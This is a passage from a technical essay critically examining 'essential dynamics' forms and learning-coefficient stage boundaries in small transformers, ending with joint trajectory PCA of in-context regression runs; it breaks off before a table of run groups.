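The idea comes from developmental biology. In 1957 C. H. Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of hills and valleys. The cell starts at the top, unspecialised, and takes one path or another at each branching point. Each path leads to a valley representing a stable cell type, as *Mapping, modeling, and reprogramming cell-fate decision making systems* (2024) explains. In his picture, genes shape the landscape from below, like pegs and ropes pulling on a canvas. *The Genomic Code* (2024) adds that the outcome for an individual cell also depends on noise.

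Mathematically, the landscape is a potential, a function that assigns a height to every state of the system. The system moves downhill and slows near critical points, where the slope is zero. The mathematician René Thom connected the milestones in Waddington's landscape with the geometry of these points, and called each critical point a "form". Hoogland and colleagues use the word in a wider sense.

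They needed a wider meaning because transformers don't seem to pass close to critical points of the loss. Some simple networks do, and their loss plateaus at each one, but the language model's test loss has no clear plateaus. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, says that in realistic models in general, the gradients never come close to vanishing. The researchers' working hypothesis is that a milestone is a critical point for only part of the data, where the model temporarily stops improving on one kind of prediction while its other predictions keep getting better.

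The landscape is only an approximation in biology too. *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points* (2024) describes later versions that add random influences and other kinds of branching. *Chreode* (2026), a model of how cells change over time, includes a rotating flow as well as a downhill one, because processes such as the cell cycle push cells in directions that are not downhill on any landscape. Training is similar, since AdamW's rescaled updates need not run straight downhill on the loss or any other fixed potential.

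### A heuristic that training exhausts

Hoogland and colleagues define the form potential as the squared distance from the model's outputs f to the form:

E(f) = ‖f − Q‖².

The form potential has the same formula as the squared-error loss on a regression task, but with Q as the target instead of the correct function. If the model really circles Q, this potential should fall, stay nearly constant for a while, and then rise as the model moves away.

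To explain how this could happen, the paper describes a toy model in which a quick heuristic works for some inputs. The heuristic is not the best answer, but the weights can move towards it easily. The gradient of the loss is then approximately the gradient of E + S, where E is the squared distance to the heuristic on those inputs and S is the squared error on the others. Training reduces E quickly and S slowly. At some point E reaches a minimum while S continues to fall, so the model has gained all it can from the heuristic but its total loss does not plateau.

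A small example makes this concrete. Suppose the correct outputs are (1, 1) and a network starts at (0, 0). Training closes the gap in the first output at a rate of 10 per unit of time and the gap in the second at a rate of 0.1. The quick heuristic is then (1, 0), and the squared distance from it at time t is

e^(−20t) + (1 − e^(−0.1t))².

This starts at 1, reaches its minimum near t = 0.4, and rises again as the network learns the second output. It stays below 1 per cent of its starting value from t = 0.23 to t = 1.05. During that time, the total squared error falls from 0.97 to 0.81.

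The example also shows that the explanation doesn't account for how flat the minimum must be. The heuristic counts as a form only if the first three derivatives of E are zero at the minimum, which makes the bottom flatter than a parabola's. In the example, the second derivative is positive, so the minimum is an ordinary one that only looks flat on a plot running from 0 to 1. The paper's toy model assumes the extra flatness instead of deriving it from the way training exhausts the heuristic.

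A second assumption is also weakest at the minimum of E, where it matters most. The approximation omits the pull away from the heuristic towards the correct answers on the same inputs, on the assumption that the pull towards the heuristic is much stronger. But at the minimum, the pull towards the heuristic can be no stronger than all the other pulls combined, or E would still be falling. The omitted pull may therefore no longer be negligible.

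### What the language model's forms contain

Each of the language model's forms is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per recorded logit. To interpret the forms, Hoogland and colleagues subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation, and examined the tokens with the most extreme values.

In Form 1, at step 7,000, many of the large positive values belong to tokens followed by the start of a new word, such as "the" in "into the interior of". Many of the large negative values belong to tokens in the middle of words that the tokeniser splits, such as "imminent" and "portrait". The researchers informally describe the form as a heuristic to keep words short. While the model learns it, other parts of the gradient can raise the logits of the correct continuations that the heuristic would suppress.

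This is almost the same pattern as in the first principal component, because Form 1, at (99, −5, 14), is nearly a multiple of PC 1. PC 1 contributes 9,801 of its squared length of 10,022, or 98 per cent. Any point far along the positive PC 1 axis would have the same interpretation, whether or not the model had circled it. The pattern is therefore informative about the main direction of change in the model's outputs, but gives little independent support for the form.

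Form 2, at step 17,700, is more distinctive because it has extreme values where the text repeats a pair of tokens, the kind of pattern that induction heads complete. In one example, "diving" appears early in a passage and again 32 tokens later, in "first-time diving". The tokeniser splits the word into "d" and "iving", and Form 2 has a large positive value at the second "d". Such repetitions are more common among tokens with values more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean than among the recorded tokens overall.

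The large negative values also often belong to repetitions, which complicates the interpretation. If the form were just a function that copies earlier text well, we would expect high logits for the correct continuations. Hoogland and colleagues call the negative examples unusual. In the first five, both tokens of the repeated pair are a placeholder character for text the software couldn't decode.

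Form 2, at coordinates (−21, 33, 30), is a real mixture of the three components. PC 2 contributes 45 per cent of its squared length, PC 3 contributes 37 per cent and PC 1 contributes 18 per cent. The researchers compared the form with PC 1 and PC 2 and found that PC 2 did not have the same concentration of repeated patterns. Their plots don't include PC 3, so the patterns might come mostly from that component. Interpreting PC 3 in the same way would settle this, as would interpreting points found by the same procedure when nothing special seems to be happening.

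### The flat potentials and the coordinate checks

Hoogland and colleagues give two further kinds of evidence, the first being that the form potentials have flat bottoms. They plotted the potentials of both language forms and three of the regression forms using the model's unsmoothed outputs, so the flatness does not come from smoothing the scores. In the language model, the test loss falls steadily while each potential is flat.

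Flatness is hard to judge from these plots, whose vertical axes run to 200,000. A rise of 2,000 takes up only 1 per cent of the height but is enough to increase the distance to a form from 50 to 67. A potential can also be flat because the model's outputs are barely changing, which keeps the distance to every point in function space nearly constant. The range of influence of language Form 2 begins 200 steps before its vertex and ends 7,300 steps after it. Contact of exactly fourth order would at first be equally flat on both sides, so this lopsided range may mean that the model slowed after the turn.

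The second kind of evidence is a set of conditions that the PC scores must meet at a form. Let γₖ be the score on component k, and let u = γₖ − qₖ be its difference from the form's coordinate. If all three plots have cusps or vertices with a shared centre, then every score must satisfy

- uγₖ′ = 0
- γₖ′² + uγₖ″ = 0
- 3γₖ′γₖ″ + uγₖ‴ = 0

The first condition means that each score must either have a turning point or equal the form's coordinate. Hoogland and colleagues checked this condition only. They set aside the scores that have turning points nearby and compared the rest with the coordinates:

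| Form | Component | Score | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | PC 1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language 2 | PC 1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language 2 | PC 2 | 33 | 33 |
| Regression 2 | PC 3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression 3 | PC 1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression 4 | PC 2 | 68 | 63 |

The numbers agree well, but four of the six comparisons would agree whenever two scores turn together. In language form 1 and regression forms 2, 3 and 4, only one score is still moving, so the curve travels parallel to that score's axis in any plot that includes it. The centre of an osculating circle always lies at right angles to the curve's direction of travel, so by construction it has the same coordinate on that axis as the curve. Small differences are expected because the other two scores don't turn at exactly the same moment.

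The second condition is harder to satisfy. If a score equals the form's coordinate, then u = 0 and the condition becomes γₖ′² = 0, so the score must also have stopped changing. But the scores are in the table because they have no turning point nearby. The two exact matches, 45 with 45 and 33 with 33, therefore fail the second condition most clearly.

### Almost every moment meets the formal definition

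The paper also gives a formal definition of a form that doesn't rely on plots. A time and a point Q make a form if the trajectory, in the three-dimensional space of the leading components, has contact of order four with a sphere centered at Q. In a plane, the same condition with a circle holds only at the vertices of the curve, but in three dimensions it holds at almost every moment.

In three dimensions, as in a plane, contact of order four sets the first three derivatives of the squared distance to zero. This gives three linear equations for Q. In a plane, Q has only two coordinates, so it can satisfy all three equations only at special times. In three dimensions, Q has three coordinates, and the equations have a solution whenever γ′, γ″ and γ‴ are linearly independent.

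Geometers call the resulting sphere the osculating sphere. *Differential geometry of space curves* (2022) constructs it as the limit of spheres through four neighbouring points on the curve, just as the osculating circle is the limit of circles through three.

The twisted cubic, (t, t², t³), shows how little the definition selects. At t = 0 the equations give Q = (0, ½, 0), and the squared distance from this point to the curve is

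t² + (t² − ½)² + t⁶ = ¼ + t⁴ + t⁶.

Its first three derivatives are zero at t = 0, so this is a form. At any other time, the solution is

Q = (2t³ + 18t⁵, ½ − 3t² − 22.5t⁴, 2t + 10t³).

| Time | Point on the curve | Centre of sphere | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.125) | (0.81, −1.66, 2.25) | 2.87 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (20, −25, 12) | 34.0 |

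Every moment on this curve is a form, each with a different centre. The form potential for any of these centres would have zero first, second and third derivatives at the matching time. Measuring distance in the full function space, as the published potentials do, still gives three equations for Q's three adjustable coordinates. With four principal components, the definition would be even weaker, because three equations would leave a line of suitable points.

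Requiring a higher order of contact could repair the definition. Uribe-Vargas, in *On Vertices, Focal Curvatures and Differential Geometry of Space Curves*, defines a vertex of a curve in n dimensions as a point where contact with the osculating sphere has order at least n + 2, one more than usual. The minimum is therefore four in a plane and five in three dimensions. The twisted cubic has no vertices under this definition, because the fourth derivative of the squared distance is 24 + 360t², which is never zero.

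One could also keep the circle instead of replacing it with a sphere, which would be closer to the image of a model in a circular orbit. *The geometry of canal surfaces and the length of curves* (2011) defines the vertices of a space curve as points where the osculating circle has extra contact with the curve. This requires the curvature to stop changing at the same moment as the curve stops twisting out of its plane. Typical space curves have no such points, as *Conformal arc-length as ½ dimensional length of the set of osculating circles* (2008) notes. An exact circular orbit, however brief, would therefore be exceptional, and one could expect to find only approximate ones.

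### The three-plot rule requires the scores to stop

Hoogland and colleagues found the forms by inspecting the three plots, which is much stricter than applying the formal definition. A trajectory can't satisfy the three-plot rule exactly while it is moving.

To see why, let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the differences between the three scores and the coordinates of Q. The squared distances to Q in the three plots are u₁² + u₂², u₁² + u₃² and u₂² + u₃². A cusp or vertex centred on Q makes the first three derivatives of each sum zero. Adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving gives u₁², so its first three derivatives are also zero. The same is true of u₂² and u₃².

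If u₁ is not zero, the first derivative of u₁², which is 2u₁u₁′, can be zero only if u₁′ is zero. If u₁ is zero, the second derivative of u₁² is 2u₁′², so u₁′ is again zero. The same holds for the other scores, so all three have zero velocity at the same moment.

Hoogland and colleagues introduced forms to describe milestones where the trajectory does not stop, and they report no points of zero velocity in the three-dimensional trajectory. The paper's Lemma B.4 correctly proves that three vertices with a shared centre imply fourth-order contact with a sphere. But a moving trajectory never meets the lemma's condition and almost always satisfies its conclusion, so the lemma can't identify special moments.

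Even a perfect orbit fails the three-plot rule. If the first two scores trace a circle at constant speed while the third stays fixed, the distance to the circle's centre never changes, and the plot of PC 1 against PC 2 shows the whole circle. But in the plot of PC 1 against PC 3, the point moves back and forth along a straight line, which has no vertex centred on Q. Tilting the circle turns the plots into ellipses, and the centres of their osculating circles don't match either.

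The rule can hold approximately, as in the regression model's second form. If PC 1 and PC 2 turn at the same moment while PC 3 keeps moving, the plot of PC 1 against PC 2 has a cusp, so the form's PC 1 coordinate should equal the PC 1 score. In the plot of PC 1 against PC 3, however, the centre of the osculating circle is one radius away from the curve along the PC 1 axis, so the two values for the coordinate differ by that radius.

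The plots can nearly agree only if the circles are small compared with the whole curve. In that case, an approximate form is a sharp turn, and Q lies close to the trajectory. This makes Q much easier to interpret than a distant function that the model orbits, because Q is close to the model's own outputs at the turn, projected onto three components.

### What a random walk would show

A random walk gives a useful comparison, because its projected curve has no milestones. Let τ measure time from the middle of the recording, running from −π/2 to π/2, and choose units in which the PC 1 score ranges from −1 to 1. The first three scores, with their signs chosen for convenience, are

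−sin τ, −½ cos 2τ and ⅓ sin 3τ.

At the midpoint, the PC 2 score reverses direction while the other two keep moving. The plots of PC 1 against PC 2 and PC 2 against PC 3 each have a vertex there, with the osculating circle centred on the origin. But the plot of PC 1 against PC 3 has an inflection, where the curve is momentarily straight and the osculating circle is infinitely large. Without this third plot, the midpoint would look like a form.

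Language Form 2 is similar, in that one score (PC 3) turns while two others keep moving. The evidence for this form therefore depends heavily on whether the plot of PC 1 against PC 2 has a vertex at step 17,700.

A flat-bottomed potential is no obstacle for a random walk. In the same units, the squared distance from the walk to its average position, counting all components, is π²/24 + τ²/2. Moving the reference point to (0, ¼, 0) changes this to

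τ²/2 + ¼ cos 2τ + a constant,

whose first three derivatives are zero at τ = 0. This is a true minimum with a flat bottom. Over the middle fifth of the recording, the potential rises by only 0.2 per cent of its full range, and over the middle half by 8 per cent. If we use the origin instead, which is the centre that the two vertices give, the minimum is an ordinary parabola. Even so, the potential rises by only 4 per cent of its range over the middle fifth.

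The flat bottoms in the published plots are therefore weak evidence by themselves. A proper test would find the best-fitting point for every checkpoint, measure how long the distance to it stays nearly constant, and check whether the claimed forms stand out from the rest of the run. Distance travelled would be a better measure of that duration than training steps, because a model that has slowed down will seem to orbit any point. Running the same analysis on simulated walks with matching step lengths would show how much flatness to expect without any milestones.

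The simultaneous turns are more informative, because a walk with perpendicular steps never produces them. In such a walk, PC 1 has no turns, and the single turn in PC 2 always comes between the two turns in PC 3. In four of the forms, two of the three scores turn near the same step. A random walk could show a similar pattern if most of its movement happened in a short burst, since all the turns would then fall close together in time. Measuring the gap between the turns by distance travelled would again help to separate the two cases.

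*Stagewise development in neural networks* says that the study of forms is at an early stage and "requires many more sanity checks". The later version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues leaves forms out of its method and results, though it still cites Waddington and Thom as motivation for studying the loss landscape. Carroll and colleagues also mark particular functions on their PC plots, but they calculate these functions from the statistics of the regression task rather than from the trajectory. They project the functions onto the same axes, so one can measure how close the model comes to a function known in advance.

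## Comparing the boundaries with those of the learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues located the boundaries between stages of training with the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how degenerate the loss is near a given setting of the weights. They then looked for forms near those boundaries and counted a nearby form as further evidence that the boundary was real. The LLC depends on the weights and the loss, while essential dynamics depends on the outputs, so an artefact of PCA would not show up in both. Agreement between the two methods would therefore be stronger evidence of stages than either alone.

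### What the learning coefficient measures

The loss is degenerate near a setting of the weights if changing the weights in some directions has little or no effect on the loss. The statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient to measure this degeneracy. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same study, defines the local learning coefficient in terms of volume.

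Take a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby settings whose loss is higher by at most a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V(ε) that these settings occupy. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (In some cases there is an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.) If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, because many nearby settings are almost as good as the minimum.

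Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. When ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the first interval becomes 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times shorter. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to the LLC.

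These contributions add up when the loss is a sum of separate terms. The loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃² has an LLC of 3/2, and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. If the loss is quadratic in every direction, the LLC is half the number of weights, so it is a little like a count of the weights in use. It doesn't measure curvature. Replacing w² with 100w² makes the valley steeper and the interval ten times shorter at every ε, but the exponent is still 1/2.

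### Estimating it at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a space of three million dimensions. Lau and colleagues developed an estimator that explores the neighbourhood of a checkpoint by taking many small, noisy steps. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss, some random noise, and a pull back towards the checkpoint. This procedure is a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The estimate is

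λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the checkpoint),

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise. If the loss is degenerate, the sampler can wander a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

The same one-weight examples show why this works. With the loss w² and no pull, the sampler visits each value of w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives an estimate of 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4.

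The pull towards the checkpoint changes these values. If the pull along a quadratic direction is as strong as the restoring force from the loss, that direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, the same as a quartic direction with no pull. The estimate therefore depends partly on curvature, although the LLC itself does not. If every direction in the language model were quadratic and there were no pull, the estimate would be half the number of weights, or about 1.68 million, but the estimates stay below 200. Some of that difference may come from the pull, so the changes in the estimate are more informative than its size.

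Applying the estimator during training raises a more basic problem, because the LLC's definition requires a local minimum and most checkpoints are not at one. On a slope, the sampler tends to drift downhill, which lowers the average loss and can make the estimate negative. The estimate could therefore rise during training just because the slope had become gentler. A stronger pull toward the checkpoint limits the drift but makes the estimate more sensitive to curvature.

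In the 2024 paper, Hoogland and colleagues admit that their use of the LLC goes beyond what the theory justifies. In the journal version, they point to earlier experiments where the estimator gave sensible results throughout training, and report stable estimates for their own models when the pull was strong enough.

They also have some evidence that the estimate does not only reflect curvature. In the regression model, they measured the second derivatives of the loss, which are dominated by its steepest directions. From about step 20,000 this curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the LLC was falling.

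For the language model, the team ran 20 independent samplers of 200 steps each at every checkpoint. For the regression model, they ran 10 samplers of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They reused the same random numbers at every checkpoint, so neighbouring estimates share much of their error. This makes the curve smoother, so its smoothness isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate.

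The LLC sampling took around 200 hours for the two-layer language model, compared with 6 hours to train the model on the same kind of processor. Essential dynamics only requires running each checkpoint on a fixed set of inputs. If its turning points reliably fell near the LLC's boundaries, researchers could use them as a quick first pass and sample only the parts of training that looked interesting.

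### From plateaus to stages

The reason for looking at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics, where one assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. The probability of the region around a local minimum depends on its free energy, which is approximately

n × loss + λ × log n.

The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. With few examples, a simple solution can have the lowest free energy despite its higher loss, but the loss matters more as the number of examples n grows. Suppose one solution has an LLC that is lower by 2 and a loss that is higher by 0.01. It dominates until there are about 1,460 examples, and then the solution with the lower loss does. The LLC would stay level while the first solution dominated and then rise by 2.

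Hoogland and colleagues apply this idea to training by analogy. They treat a rise or fall in the LLC as a stage and the pause before or after it as a boundary. The analogy is loose because training follows a single path through weight space instead of spreading probability over all of it. The standard account also doesn't explain why the LLC falls in some stages, which they call an open problem.

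To find the plateaus, they fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates with a Gaussian process. They then look for places where the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of training time is zero. This is easy when the LLC switches between rising and falling. But if it rises, slows down and rises again, the slope may get close to zero without reaching it. For these cases they set a tolerance and put the boundary where the slope is closest to zero, provided it is within the tolerance.

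Four of the eight boundaries depend on this tolerance: steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model, and steps 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression model. They also depend on using logarithmic time. An LLC that rises by 1 every 1,000 steps has a logarithmic slope of 1 at step 1,000 but 100 at step 100,000, so a late plateau has to be much flatter per step to count as one. The other four boundaries are peaks and troughs, which occur at the same step in linear and logarithmic time.

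When Hoogland and colleagues loosened the tolerance for the regression model, they found four more candidate boundaries, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which doubled the total. The model's behaviour gives some support to the one at 23,000. Around then, the model's predictions for later inputs in a sequence stopped improving relative to those for earlier inputs. The stricter tolerance may therefore have excluded a real change.

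The amount of smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints also affect where the boundaries fall. The regression curve uses 190 checkpoints, and after the early part of training many of them are about 5,000 steps apart. A boundary at step 40,000 could easily be off by a few thousand steps.

### What the models learned in each stage

The procedure gives five stages for each model:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
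|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Task prior |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
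| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialisation |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialisation |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

In its first stage, the language model learns to predict the next token from the current one alone. Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens) in the training text. The two were closest around step 900, when the mismatch was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

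In the second stage, the model learns common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the pieces that make up "Linux" or "Python". This requires knowing their order. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers set its positional embedding (the learned numbers that encode each token's position) to zero. This barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards.

The model's behaviour therefore supports the step-900 boundary well. The team also trained a one-layer model, which went through the same changes at the same step. In that model, however, step 900 was the second LLC boundary instead of the first, because the LLC had also fallen between steps 400 and 900. The researchers did not look closely into why.

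The induction circuit forms in the third and fourth stages. Two previous-token heads begin to develop in the first layer, followed by two induction heads in the second layer, and in-context learning improves. The boundary at step 8,500 is less sharp than this suggests, because the heads that later form the circuit already began to read from and write to the same directions near the start of the second stage.

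The regression model first learns the task prior, predicting zero whatever the context. The average squared prediction reaches its lowest value, 0.1, slightly after step 1,000. In the second stage, the model learns to infer the hidden task from the examples in its context.

In the third and fourth stages, the model keeps improving on typical sequences but gets worse on inputs much larger than those it usually sees. Meanwhile, many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, shrink to zero. This makes some of the weights after them irrelevant, which may explain part of the fall in the LLC, though the researchers have not shown how much.

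They found no significant development in the last stage of either model. In the regression model, the LLC rises by 3.56 during this stage, less than the standard deviation of 4.2 between repeated estimates. But reusing the random numbers may cancel some of that error in comparisons between checkpoints, and the stage appears in all five training runs. The model's behaviour also provides some support for the boundary at step 320,000, since its performance on unusually large inputs worsens until around then and stays roughly constant afterwards.

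### The distance between boundaries and forms

The forms line up with the boundaries as follows:

| Model | LLC boundary | Matching form | Gap in steps | Gap relative to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | None | – | – |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 | 500 later | 8% |
| Language | 8,500 | None | – | – |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 | 700 later | 4% |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 later | 150% |
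| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | 5,500 earlier | 14% |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | 19,900 earlier | 16% |
| Regression | 320,000 | None | – | – |
| Regression | None | 168,900 | – | – |

Five of the six forms have a matching boundary. Of the eight boundaries, those at steps 900, 8,500 and 320,000 have no matching form.

The language matches are close, but the form at step 7,000 is inside the short third stage. Its range of influence, from step 6,500 to step 10,000, covers both the start and the end of that stage, so it isn't clear which boundary the form marks.

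The regression matches are looser. The form at step 2,500 comes well into the second stage, and its range of influence only begins at step 1,800. Smoothing may have displaced it, particularly if the reported smoothing width is in checkpoints. The 5,500-step gap at the second boundary is about the same as the spacing between LLC checkpoints there, so the spacing may explain it. The 19,900-step gap at the third boundary is too large for that explanation and is almost a quarter of the length of the stage that ends there.

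Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the form at step 168,900 belongs to a substage ending at step 220,000, one of the extra candidate boundaries. The form is close to the middle of that substage, 42,900 steps after the boundary at step 126,000 and 51,100 steps before the candidate. The original reason for looking at forms was that they might occur near the end of a stage. Counting this form as corroboration relaxes that criterion to falling anywhere inside a stage. Every form does that, so it is not evidence of where the boundaries are.

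The missing form at step 900 is a more serious problem for essential dynamics, because this boundary has some of the strongest behavioural evidence. The language model's loss fell more in the first 900 steps than in the remaining 49,100. But because the checkpoints are evenly spaced, those first steps supply less than 2 per cent of the rows in the PCA, and the smoothing may have blurred any remaining trace of the boundary. A separate PCA on the first few thousand steps would show whether the full-run analysis missed a feature of the curve there.

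### Whether chance could explain the matches

The paper doesn't test how often forms would fall this close to a boundary by chance. As a rough calculation, if the language model's two forms occurred at random times in the first 25,000 steps, each would have a 22 per cent chance of being within 700 steps of one of the four boundaries, and both would be that close about 5 per cent of the time. If the times are random on a logarithmic scale from step 900 and the gaps are measured as ratios, the chance for both is about 2 per cent.

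For the regression model, a random time in the first 320,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of being within 19,900 steps of a boundary. At least three of four random times would be that close about 15 per cent of the time. On a logarithmic scale, only two of the four forms are within a factor of 1.19 of a boundary, and four random times would match at least that well in about 15 per cent of cases. Only the language matches are therefore somewhat surprising under this test.

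Even this probably overstates the evidence. A random walk turns early if its first steps are the longest, so turning points don't occur at random times. The LLC is also likely to change most while the network is changing quickly. The two methods could therefore mark similar times because both respond to the pace of training, without finding the same developmental event. Comparing the boundaries with turning points from simulated random walks with matching step lengths would help to separate these explanations.

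The learning rate schedule is another possible shared cause of the boundaries in the regression run, but the evidence here is more reassuring because the learning rate peaked at step 250,000 and neither method places a boundary there.

The matching also involved human judgement. Hoogland and colleagues found the forms by inspecting plots, and the published plots colour the curve by LLC stage. They don't describe a procedure for choosing the forms without knowing the boundaries, or a rule for how close a form must be to a boundary to count as a match.

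Their comparison of the LLC with curvature shows how much such a rule matters. The 2024 paper reports that curvature reveals two of the regression model's four boundaries, but the journal version lowers the count to one. Both report that the curvature changes direction around steps 20,000 and 120,000. The count apparently changed because the researchers became stricter about what they accepted as a match.

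Another weakness is that the forms come from only two runs, the single language run and one of the five regression runs (seed 1). The LLC results now have much broader support, since Hoogland and colleagues report LLC curves for five runs of each model in the journal version. The first four language stages appear in every run, although the last stage splits further in three of them. All five regression stages appear in every run, at nearly the same times.

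It is less clear how independent the regression runs are. According to one appendix, they differ in initial weights and data order, but according to another, all the models start from the same initial weights. If the runs share initial weights, their close agreement is less surprising.

Changing something that delays in-context learning, such as the learning rate, would show whether the form near step 34,500 moves with the boundary near step 40,000. This would be more informative than looking for forms in the other runs, because the regression boundaries hardly move between seeds, so forms at fixed times would match them in every run.

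The agreement so far is suggestive for the language model, where it rests on two matches, and weak for the regression model. Someone using only the forms would have missed three of the LLC's eight boundaries and added one that the LLC doesn't support.

### How the study changed before publication

The next versions of the study dropped the comparison. The 2024 workshop paper *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, describes the LLC as the way to divide the language model's training into stages, and its abstract doesn't mention essential dynamics.

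The journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Its method has four steps, none of which is essential dynamics: train the models, track the LLC, divide training at the plateaus, and look for changes in structure and behaviour. The eight boundaries are identical to those in the 2024 paper, which confirms that the forms did not influence where the researchers put them. In discussing related work, Hoogland and colleagues cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on how hard it is to study the loss landscape with methods such as PCA.

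They also became more cautious about the LLC itself. In an earlier title they wrote that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, but in the final title they only join the two with "and". They describe the findings in the abstract as "suggestive evidence" of a link, and leave for future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model.

A comment on the preprint says that the researchers removed the essential dynamics material and developed it in separate work. It doesn't mention a fault in the method or a failure to replicate the forms. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues continued to use trajectory PCA in 2025, but to compare many training runs instead of looking for forms in a single run.

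## Mapping many training runs by their behaviour

If bends reflect what networks learn, runs trained under different conditions should bend at different times or in different directions. Checking this requires plotting all the runs on the same axes, which joint trajectory PCA provides by fitting one set of components to all their checkpoints.

Suppose two networks each have two outputs, and a researcher saves three checkpoints of each network. Network A's outputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and network B's are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −1). In a joint PCA, the first component is the first output, which measures the progress both networks share and explains 67 per cent of the variance. The second component is the second output, which separates the networks at the last checkpoint and explains the other 33 per cent.

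If the researcher ran PCA on each network separately, A's first component would tilt 28 degrees one way and B's 28 degrees the other. The two plots would be identical, apart from the arbitrary signs of the components, and would not show the only difference between the networks.

### Two solutions to the same problem

Carroll and colleagues applied joint trajectory PCA to in-context linear regression, the problem that Hoogland and colleagues' second test model solves. Hoogland and colleagues drew a new task for every sequence, but Carroll and colleagues drew a fixed list of M tasks before training and picked one at random for each sequence. M is called the task diversity. Each task is a list of eight numbers, and each sequence has 16 input-output pairs.

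A model can solve this problem in two ways. The first is ridge regression, which estimates the task from the examples in the context:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, Y lists their outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise (0.125 here), and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly when there are few examples. Ridge regression doesn't use the list of training tasks, so it works just as well on new tasks.

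The second solution is called dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. It requires the model to memorise the M training tasks. The estimate is a weighted average of these tasks, in which task m has a weight proportional to

exp(−(squared errors of task m on the examples so far, added up) / 2σ²).

For example, suppose a task is a single number, the memorised tasks are 1 and −1, and the context has one example with input 1 and output 0.6. Ridge regression estimates the task as 0.6/1.125 = 0.53. dMMSE puts nearly all its weight on the first memorised task, so its estimate is 1.00. This is almost exactly right if the true task is 1, but ridge regression is much closer if the true task is a new one, such as 0.5.

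On the training tasks, dMMSE has the lowest possible expected loss for any finite M. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows, because the distribution of the sampled tasks gets closer to the bell curve they were drawn from, which ridge regression assumes. With unlimited tasks, the two solutions are the same.

Both formulas give a prediction for every input, so each has an output vector that can be plotted on the map as a landmark. Carroll and colleagues computed the components from the networks alone and projected the landmarks afterwards, so the landmarks did not influence the axes.

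### The 24 runs

The researchers trained 24 transformers, 23 on different numbers of tasks from 1 to 32,768 and one on unlimited tasks. Each transformer had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, started from the same initial weights, and trained for 150,000 steps.

Each longer task list contained all the shorter ones, so one task appeared in every list. The inputs for the map were 512 sequences from this shared task. With 16 predictions per sequence, each checkpoint has an output vector of 8,192 numbers. Each run had 2,203 checkpoints, which gives the joint table 52,872 rows.

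Every model is tested on the shared task, which is part of its own training distribution. Differences on the map therefore reflect how a model arrives at its predictions rather than whether it was trained on the task. However, the map covers behaviour on only that task.

### Where the runs went

The first two components explain 27.5 per cent of the variance. The PC 1 score closely follows each model's loss on the shared task, so it mostly measures how far learning has progressed. The PC 2 score tracks the contrast between ridge regression and dMMSE.

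The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contribute most to PC 2. The model makes these predictions after only two to four examples, which is too few for ridge regression to determine eight unknown numbers but can be enough for dMMSE to identify the right task from a short list. With more examples, the two solutions give nearly the same predictions, so a map built only from the last prediction in each sequence would have shown much less of the difference between them.

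The runs fall into these groups, where the last column gives the step at which the loss on new tasks was lowest:

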